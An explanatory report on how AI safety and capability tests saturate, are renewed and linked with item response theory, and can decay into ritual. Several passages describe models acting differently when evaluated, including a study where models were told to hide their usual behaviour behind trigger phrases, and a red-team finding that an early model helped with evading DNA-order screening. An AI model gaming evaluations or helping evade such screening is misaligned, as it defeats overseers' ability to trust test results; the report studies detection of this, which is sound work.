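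### Task length and research skill

METR, the testing organisation, measures ability by task length, an approach it introduced in March 2025. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

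Here h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and h = 8 hours, a model succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks and about 94 per cent of half-hour ones.

A time horizon can grow from minutes to months without any change to its definition, but the length of the available tasks limits what can be measured. If the longest tasks take eight hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon solves about 67 per cent of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 80 per cent. With 20 such tasks, that gap is no larger than its standard error, so the test can't reliably show that one horizon is twice the other. METR therefore has to keep adding longer tasks and paying people to complete them.

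AISI has applied the same idea to mathematics problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it puts Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. On a percentage scale, an eightfold increase like this could easily appear as a gain of only a few points if scores were already near the maximum.

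Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but the model crossed most of the fixed thresholds in its tests of AI research skill. On a collection of small research projects, it scored 0.612, just above the threshold of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had also passed. In another task, it made a piece of code 427 times faster using an experimental set of tools. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert 40 hours. On an easier test, however, Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 of 45 long tasks from SWE-bench Verified, below the threshold of 22.5. OpenAI later found faulty tasks in that benchmark, which could be part of the reason.

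Anthropic fell back on asking 16 of its technical staff whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five and found that they had meant a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so the official result was 0 out of 16. It apparently didn't question the 11, although some of them could also have changed their minds. Anthropic called its case for ruling out this capability more tenuous than for any earlier model.

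METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the risk report that Anthropic based on this evidence. METR lists other evidence on Opus 4.6, including its own time-horizon estimates and early results from MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild whole programs. The search for new measures continued with the next generations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the newest Claude card includes a METR report on capabilities. OpenAI's rule-out did not last long. GPT-6 Astra was below the company's High level for AI self-improvement on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it 75 days later.

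### What developers do when a test runs out

The options differ greatly in speed and in how much skilled labour they need.

| Response | Time needed | People needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh an automated test | Up to about 3 months for OpenAI's new ExploitBench | Few, once the test exists | The next model may pass it |
| Outside expert testing | 18 days for SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra | A specialist team | Hard to repeat for every version |
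| Trial with human participants | 2 to 4 days of work, plus recruiting and grading | 20 biologists in one Anthropic trial | Too small to detect modest effects |
| Staff survey | Short | 16 employees | Rests on opinion |
| Assume the ability is present | None | None for the test | The cost moves to safeguards |

Developers can run automated tests on every version of a model, including the one they release. Trials take too long for that, so Anthropic ran its trials and expert red-teaming on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and used the automated scores to check that it was similar to the released one. Saturated tests are less useful even for this comparison, because versions that differ can both score near the maximum.

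In an uplift trial, one group works with the model and a control group works without it. In one Anthropic trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to plan new biological procedures. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 showed no statistically significant improvement over Opus 4.5. A trial with about ten people in each group is likely to detect only differences larger than about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a real but moderate improvement. The participants' work alone took up to 400 hours.

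In another trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants averaged 8.4 failures with Claude Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. They had two, four and three days respectively, so the worse result for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 may only reflect the shorter time. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts about how plans fail in a real laboratory. None of the three models' averages fell below either threshold. The lower threshold keeps the trial useful for longer, because models must improve further before it can no longer rule anything out.

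Expert red-teaming gives a fuller picture of a model's weaknesses and can lead to quick repairs. More than a dozen specialists examined Opus 4.6 and found it useful for summarising literature and generating ideas, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its team got access on 26 October, sent first findings four days later and delivered the final report on 13 November, four days before release. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading checks on synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

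The remaining option is to stop trying to prove that the ability is absent. Anthropic did this for Opus 4, and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. In hacking, OpenAI went further and concluded from the tests that Astra had reached the Critical level. Assuming the ability is present saves testing but makes release more expensive. OpenAI encrypts stored copies of the model and monitors all the model's tool use, at what it calls significant computing cost. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology and hacking safeguards, which the company says allow it to serve all users. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

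If a developer assumes that a model has the ability, the case for safety depends on safeguard evaluations, which also saturate. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets capability tests. Since February 2026, its safety policy has put less weight on strict rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

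### Estimated lifespans

The dates below mark when a test stopped supporting the conclusion that people used it for, which often happened before scores reached the ceiling.

| Test | Appeared | Used by | Stopped informing | Lifespan | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | Early 2022 | 2024 | About 3 years | No single successor |
| OpenAI's standard refusal set | Before GPT-6 | Before GPT-6 | By September 2026 | Unknown | Production Benchmarks |
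| LAB-Bench, multiple-choice error finding | July 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 | 2 months | Open-ended version |
| Anthropic's automated ASL-4 biology tests | By May 2025 | May 2025 | February 2026 | At least 9 months | Trials and expert red-teaming |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 18 months | Attacks on real software |
| AISI's The Last Ones | By April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Unknown | Zero Energy |
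| AISI's Zero Energy | After April 2026 | By December 2026 | September 2026 | At most 5 months | Not yet announced |
| METR's time horizons | March 2025 | By early 2026 | Still in use in early 2026 | At least 11 months | Longer tasks |

Four of the dangerous-capability tests have usable start and end dates. If such tests fail at a constant rate, the best estimate of their average lifespan is the total time in service divided by the number of failures. That gives (2 + 9 + 18 + 5)/4, or 8.5 months, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 31 months. This estimate is probably too low, because people are more likely to write about tests that fail. Including the open-ended LAB-Bench questions as a fifth test, which has not failed after 26 months, raises the estimate to 15 months, with an interval from about 7 to 55. That is probably a little too high, because the open-ended version is newer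 than the original questions.

The estimates for each kind of test are even less certain. Biology quizzes have lasted from two months to more than two years, depending on the answer format and the threshold. Hacking tests may not be lasting as long as they used to. Zero Energy was far harder than Cybench but lasted less than a third as long, though this compares only two tests. OpenAI's newest prompt-injection tests lasted one model generation. The only figure for truthfulness tests is three years, from a period when models improved more slowly.

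A new hacking test takes about as long to build as it then lasts. AISI made and tested its harder ranges within eight months, and OpenAI published its refreshed ExploitBench about three months after the oldest flaws in it were disclosed. Biology tests can take longer because experts have to write the questions and other experts have to answer them. For one test of 156 questions, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, sent the questions for independent review and then tested 12 more experts. Building a test from existing unpublished data is quicker. Even so, the newest automated test of expert-level biology that MCNAIR found at Anthropic dates from 28 May 2026, although Mythos 5.1 came out in September.

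A developer that waits for a test to fail before starting on the next will have no working test for some of the time. If a test lasts L months and its replacement takes b months to build, the fraction of time without a test is b/(L + b). With a lifespan of 8.5 months, that is about a quarter if building takes three months and almost half if it takes eight. Starting earlier closes the gap, but then the builders have to guess how capable models will be when the test is ready. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

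## How can a test be renewed without losing comparison with the past?

A test that never changes becomes too easy or leaks into training data, but once it changes, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. This happened to OpenAI when it replaced its refusal tests. School examinations have the same problem, because each year's pupils need new questions and a fair comparison with last year's pupils. Examiners can repeat some old questions alongside the new ones and use them to put both years' results on a single scale. This also works for AI models, as long as the repeated questions stay out of their training data.

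### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question (or item) is from the same table of results. A common version gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply P rises as θ passes b, and exp is the exponential function. P is 50 per cent when θ equals b, and 73 per cent when θ is one unit above b and a = 1.

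A percentage score depends on which questions the model was asked, but its ability, θ, doesn't if the formula fits. A model that gets 50 per cent on hard items has the same ability as one that gets 88 per cent on items two units easier.

The formula also shows how a test ages. An item's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much it reveals about a model's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the items' total information. The table assumes a = 1.

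| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer (per cent) | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.045 | 553 |

Once models' ability is three units above a test's difficulty, measuring them equally well takes more than five times as many items. Items with high discrimination lose their information faster as models improve. With a discrimination of a = 2, an item's information is 1.0 when ability matches difficulty but only about 0.01 when ability is three units higher. A test that will stay in use for years therefore needs some items that are much too hard for current models.

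### Linking two versions

The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the result. Each analysis therefore has to choose a zero, often the average ability of the models tested. If next year's models are better, that zero moves up, and an unchanged question gets a lower difficulty.

Linking corrects for this by using items that both versions share. Suppose the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.7 on the new one. The questions are the same, so the new zero must lie 1.2 units higher:

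θ_old = θ_new + (0.5 − (−0.7)) = θ_new + 1.2

A model with an ability of 0.3 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.5 on the old one.

The same conversion can preserve a safety threshold. For example, a developer might treat a score of 80 per cent on a hazardous-knowledge test as a warning sign. If every item has a = 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, that score corresponds to an ability of about 1.9. The developer then writes harder items, with a difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale. A model with the same ability would score only 47 per cent on these, so that becomes the new threshold. Without the conversion, a score of 50 per cent on the new test might look reassuring even though it is above the threshold.

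Sometimes two versions of a test differ in their units as well as their zero point, and converting between them then requires a multiplier. METR changed its time-horizon test from version 1.0 to 1.1, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares the seven systems that have results on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version went with roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95 per cent confidence interval about 2.0 to 2.6). Continuing the old series with the new figures would probably overstate how fast the horizon is growing, though seven systems are too few to say by how much.

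Linking also assumes that the two versions measure the same ability, that the shared items have stayed equally hard relative to the other items, and that testers use the same conditions, including prompts and tools. MMLU-Pro does not meet the first assumption as a successor to MMLU, because it changed the subject matter, the number of answer options and how much reasoning the questions require. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends planning the link in advance, with shared systems or items that cover the whole range of earlier scores and several model families.

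### When the shared items leak

If the shared items are contaminated, progress looks faster than it is. In the example above, suppose some of the new models have memorised some of the shared items, so that the items' average difficulty on the new scale appears to be −1.2 instead of −0.7. The correction grows from 1.2 to 1.7, and the model with an ability of 0.3 comes out at 2.0 on the old scale instead of 1.5. Every new model gains the same half a unit, including those that have never seen the leaked items.

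Two leaked items out of ten would cause an error of that size if each appeared 2.5 units easier. Using the median shift of the ten items instead of the average would largely remove the error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a robust linking method for tests that keep changing. It gives more weight to shared items with more responses, drops those with unstable estimates, and requires only that the shared items as a group keep their difficulty. But leaks all make items appear easier, so their effects don't cancel out. If most of the shared items have leaked, the clean ones look like outliers.

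Leaked test questions can distort a scale of ability without changing the order of the models on it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a scale built from many benchmarks to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices are falling. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (its correlation with the original was 0.998). But it changed the spacing between them enough to move the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49. A threshold on such a scale would be just as sensitive to the spacing.

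AI testers can give a new test to old models, whereas schools can rarely retest former students. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions by running the same models on all of them, so the sets need no questions in common. An old model can't have memorised questions written after its training ended, which removes one source of error. However, the old model must still be available, and it must be able to answer some of the new questions, because a score of zero shows only that the test is too hard for it.

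### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI uses shared models to combine 41 benchmarks in its *Overview* into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the paper that introduced the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is the one above with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

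expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. If the same models score 80 per cent on one benchmark and 30 per cent on another, the second is harder. An easy benchmark from 2020 and a hard one from 2026 may have no models in common, but models tested on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two.

The current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a record at the time, according to *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 was larger than the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

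Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why some benchmarks last longer than others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more capability points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. At Fable 5.2's level, the formula predicts 91 per cent on WeirdML and 99.8 per cent on ARC-AGI, so only WeirdML would still have useful room for higher scores.

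The index is least reliable at the extremes. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. A perfect score would imply infinite capability under the formula, so Epoch AI replaces 100 per cent with 99.9. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 per cent corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99 per cent to 22 points above it. A model's other results will reduce the effect on its estimated capability, but the estimate still depends on the replacement value, as Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

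Old scores can also change after publication because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together whenever it adds data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's index by tuning it for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low overall despite being very capable in its field. The second limit is serious for safety because a model could be ordinary on most benchmarks and dangerous in virology. Ho and colleagues found milder specialisation in Claude models, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

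### Eight safety benchmarks and three abilities

A single number describes a model's performance on safety benchmarks poorly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the formula to 192 models' results on eight benchmarks containing 5,255 items. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team counted the safe response to each prompt as correct, so "ability" here means a tendency to give the responses the benchmark rewards.

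They then looked for underlying factors that would explain why some benchmarks rank models alike. One factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the models' abilities, two for 69 per cent and three for 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind, particularly if the average includes several refusal tests and only one test of excessive refusal. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused.

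The labels are tentative. The truthfulness factor includes a refusal test, Do-Not-Answer, and one method for counting factors pointed to two instead of three. But the evidence against a single factor is strong, so testers should link each ability separately when they renew a safety test. If a new version contains a larger share of truthfulness questions, a single link will make the change in content look like a change in the models.

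#### Choosing ten questions

The study also used adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. Ask the question that gives the most information at that ability.
3. Update the estimate from the answer, then choose the next question.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks, one of which has 11,435 items but results from only 29 models. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the full scores, which reduces the number of questions by 97 to 99 per cent. The errors were 18 to 34 per cent smaller than those from ten random questions. This advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, and with 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of eight benchmarks.

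Shorter tests reveal fewer questions each time, so a stock of secret questions could last longer. But adaptive testing tends to pick the same highly informative questions, and those would be the first to leak unless testers limit how often they use each one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that the questions that work best today may not be informative about future models.

Choosing items by their estimated discrimination is also risky, because some estimates are high by chance. When the researchers split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28 per cent of it in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68 per cent.

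#### Checking individual models

Item response theory also gives the probability of a whole pattern of answers. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for models that hide their usual behaviour during a test. They told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every question, and in others it covered only one category of harm or prompts containing a trigger phrase.

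The pattern check caught 90 per cent of the runs limited to one category and 97 per cent of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35 per cent of those in which the model was more cautious throughout. A model that is cautious on everything looks like a safer model. A second check, which used 40 questions to compare the model's ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84 per cent of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 per cent of each kind of run.

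The researchers set the pattern check to flag 10 per cent of genuine models. If 5 in every 100 models behaved selectively and the check caught 90 per cent of them, it would flag four or five selective models and nine or ten genuine ones. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct, so a warning is a reason to investigate further.

A third check compares a model's individual answers with stored ones. With 500 questions per model, it identified 13 of 14 distinct models, so it could show whether a company still serves the model that testers examined. The models in the study had been instructed to hide their behaviour, though, and a model trained to evade these checks might be much harder to catch.

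### Where new questions come from

Linking preserves the scale, but somebody still has to write new questions. LiveBench, a general test of language models, takes many of its questions from recent material, such as mathematics contests, news articles and summaries of new scientific papers. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, describe replacing about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test changes roughly every six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep the new questions private for a month.

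Successive versions of LiveBench share about five sixths of their questions, which is plenty to link their scores, but small errors accumulate with each link. If each monthly link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error after six links is 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24. LiveBench's own ranking instead relies on rerunning 40 to 50 current models on about 200 questions a month. This keeps the current ranking fair, but a score of 60 per cent this month doesn't indicate the same ability as 60 per cent a year ago.

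New questions also need to be harder. White and colleagues aim for tasks on which the best models score between 30 and 70 per cent, close to the level at which a question gives the most information about a model's ability. Even so, the top models on LiveBench were later almost tied. Adding new questions works well for hacking evaluations, where newly disclosed flaws supply material with known dates, as in OpenAI's refreshed ExploitBench. It works less well for tests of deception, which have no regular supply of new cases with known answers.

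#### Questions that fool the current model

*Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform where people write examples that the current model gets wrong but another person gets right. Developers can train the next model on these examples, and the writers then look for the new model's weaknesses. New examples get harder to supply as the model is updated. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds of this process and found that writers fooled a regularly updated model less and less often, but fooled an unchanging model at a fairly constant rate.

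*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, proves that progress can stall even under generous assumptions. In each round, developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε, people find all of its mistakes, and the organisers mix those mistakes with the earlier data for the next round. With a perfect learner, no two models would make the same mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right. With an imperfect learner, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε² if the starting data resemble the real task closely enough. For an ε of 5 per cent, ε² is 0.25 per cent.

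After that, more rounds may bring no improvement. Each new model must learn from a growing mixture of old and new mistakes. It is still allowed some errors, and these can fall on cases that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are tasks on which the error never drops below the order of ε². Running several such processes and combining their models reaches ε³ but is much harder to organise.

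Wrong labels make the problem worse. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and a model makes real mistakes on another 1 per cent of examples, half of its apparent mistakes are label errors. If a better model makes real mistakes on only 0.1 per cent, label errors account for about 91 per cent of its apparent mistakes. When new test data are drawn from those apparent mistakes, they consist mostly of mislabelled examples.

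The proof concerns models trained on the collected examples, so it applies to developers who repeatedly retrain a model on the attacks that got past it. It doesn't show that a test set built this way must stop working. The main problem with such a test set is that questions chosen because one model failed them unfairly make that model look worse than an equally able rival. Linking can correct for this only if other questions, chosen without looking at any model's answers, connect the new set to the old one.

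#### Generated tasks and hidden reserves

A program can also produce new questions. LiveBench adds spelling mistakes to recent scientific summaries for the model to correct, and shuffles the plots of new films for the model to put back in order. The original text provides the right answer, and new versions take almost no effort to make. If the rule for making questions stays the same, their average difficulty should too, which makes it easier to link scores across versions. But a model can learn the rule without seeing any particular question, and a program that makes good spelling exercises may not be able to make a realistic test of whether a model would help a terrorist.

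Testers who can't write questions continually can hold some back. Suppose they write 600 questions and divide them into six blocks of 100. They use blocks 1 and 2 in the first round, blocks 2 and 3 in the second, and so on. This gives them five rounds, and consecutive rounds share 100 questions. If 50 models take each round and the questions match their abilities, the standard error of each link is about 0.04. The leaks in the earlier example caused an error of 0.5, more than ten times as large, so keeping the shared questions secret matters more than having many of them.

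It is difficult to keep test questions secret when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because testers have to send the questions there. Testers can look for leaks by publishing some questions and comparing the model's scores on the public and private parts. With 100 public and 400 private questions of equal difficulty, and a model that gets about 90 per cent right, the gap has to exceed about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this check can detect only large leaks.

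### Measuring more than accuracy

Some tests can remain useful without new questions. CORE-Bench Hard gives an AI agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues read records of agents' work on the test after the best agents had come close to full marks. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in an output file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

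The corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. It was saturated from the start: one agent solved every task and several others missed only one. A further set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, was saturated as well, so the high scores did not depend on familiar subjects. But the agents still differed in other ways. Agents based on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were both 97.4 per cent accurate, but the first cost about 60 per cent less to run. In repeated trials, agents succeeded 93 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

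The software that lets a model run commands and handle files also made a large difference to accuracy. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3 per cent of the tasks with one such program and 94.9 per cent with another. Whoever renews a test should therefore record the software used and rerun some old models with the new software, so that gains from better software are not mistaken for gains from a better model.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results faster. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. The sample was small, and the participants were studying their own benchmark. The experiment didn't establish whether the results were correct.

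Repeating the same questions can reveal differences that a single attempt misses. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It groups the prompts into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

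Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time. Stricter scoring also widens the gap between models, turning 98 and 96 per cent into 92 and 85, but it magnifies the effect of chance just as much. It does add information about whether a model always fails the same few prompts or occasionally fails many of them. Each of the top five solved every family at least once, so most of their failures seem to come from inconsistency rather than a missing skill. Inconsistency also matters for safeguards, because attackers can keep trying until one fails.

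Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt for the exam only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, got it wrong in four attempts. Those five may therefore score somewhat lower than equally good models that were not used in the selection. About a fifth of the prompts are public, and the rest are in reserve. To compare the consistency of new models with that of earlier generations, researchers will have to run the older models again, because most past leaderboards recorded only an overall score and not whether a model could repeat its successes.

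## When does safety testing become a ritual, and what prevents it?

Safety testing becomes a ritual when a developer runs the required tests properly but no result could change what it does next. Similar ritual compliance is familiar from accounting, nursing homes and car testing. AI companies show some of the same signs, since they mostly choose their own tests and decide themselves what a bad result means. But in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests, so results can still stop a release. Rules make ritual less likely if they specify in advance when a test expires, what happens after a failure and who runs the test.

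### Comfort instead of proof

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits, which he called rituals of comfort, often reassure people without establishing much. Braithwaite's *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008) explains that an institution that relies on audits for reassurance needs them not to find too many problems. Chief executives who want to report good profits tend to replace awkward auditors with docile ones. Critics questioned how such effects persist and change over time. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers with a model in which the audit trail, the records kept for checking, shapes the organisation.

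Braithwaite and two colleagues found something similar in nursing homes and called it ritualism, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton for accepting the approved way of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. In one American study that Braithwaite cites, staff recorded turning 95 per cent of the residents at risk of pressure sores every two hours, but observers found that 78 per cent were not moved even every three hours. In another study, researchers put invisible fluorescent marks on the knots of physical restraints. Most of the time, staff who had recorded untying a restraint had left it tied.

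A sound measure can also lose its value once inspections depend on it. Counting how many residents attend activities worked well in a trial, but when inspectors adopted the count, homes wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the numbers.

Some rituals look scientific. US rules, for example, told inspectors to pick residents for close review at random, say six out of 60. If three of the 60 have suffered abuse, a random six will miss all of them 72 per cent of the time. Some inspectors quietly broke the rule and swapped in a resident they had seen with a black eye.

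This can happen without anyone being cynical. Politicians want to show that they have responded to a scandal, and a new check lets them do so immediately. Major scandals at any one agency are usually years apart, so a minister can leave office while the check still appears to work.

Benchmarks, like DARPA's speech contests, began partly as a response to outsiders' distrust. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) compares benchmarks to the cost-benefit analysis that US Army engineers adopted under political pressure, and argues that they calm disputes between researchers. A benchmark score can do this whether or not it measures the right thing. DARPA's contests gave people information as well as reassurance. A test becomes a ritual when it still reassures people but no longer informs them.

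### Four signs

A useful test differs from a ritual in how much it improves decisions. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, releasing a safe model brings 10 units of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. Releasing every model gives an average net benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 units per model. Suppose a test then catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If the developer holds back every flagged model, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50, or 7.55 units, so the test adds 3.55 units per model.

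A safety test is useless if every model passes it or if the developer releases flagged models anyway. It does harm if people drop other precautions because a model passed.

Outsiders can rarely do this sum for a real test, but they can look for four signs:

- No result has ever changed a decision.
- The company under test chooses the test.
- Nobody has laid down what follows a failure.
- The company still reports a saturated test as evidence.

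A short unbroken run of passes is weak evidence that a test has stopped working. With the figures above, and ignoring false alarms, a working test would stop 8 per cent of models. It would still pass ten releases in a row 43 per cent of the time, but it would pass 50 in a row less than 2 per cent of the time.

Distrust of a test doesn't show that it has become a ritual. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about language model leaderboards and concluded that all of them distrusted the rankings but used them anyway. One treated a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". This use isn't ritual, because the ranking still affects which models the researcher tries. The three language researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, and one called this a tradition. Such comparisons are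 closer to ritual, especially when they have no bearing on the paper's question. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Five of the eight participants had barely heard of leaderboards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all eight relied on them. The paper's text describes all eight as sceptical, but its chart shows six. Seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations.

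### Volkswagen's test mode

Regulators used to measure car exhaust almost entirely in laboratories. The car stood on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds, so manufacturers knew what the test would involve. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this sequence. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It switched on the full emission controls during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

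The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed the problem without looking for fraud. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road, and they published their results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road too.

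After road measurements revealed the gap, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

AI models that recognise a test and change their behaviour resemble Volkswagen's cars, but there are important differences. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test mode on purpose, whereas a language model can pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it. A regulator may therefore find that a model behaves differently in tests and in use, with nobody to blame. A car also emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so a few hours on the road are enough to measure them. A model may attempt something seriously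 harmful only once in a million conversations, and nobody can wait for a real biological attack to see whether it was correct to rule out that risk. The car's software could not detect the measuring equipment in the boot, but a model might recognise monitoring in real use.

OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model is the closest thing to a road test for AI. But OpenAI runs the test itself, whereas the Volkswagen case depended on someone outside the company having access to a car.

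### Euro NCAP's moving stars

Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. When it published its first results in 1997, car makers complained that the criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo earned four within months, and in 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five.

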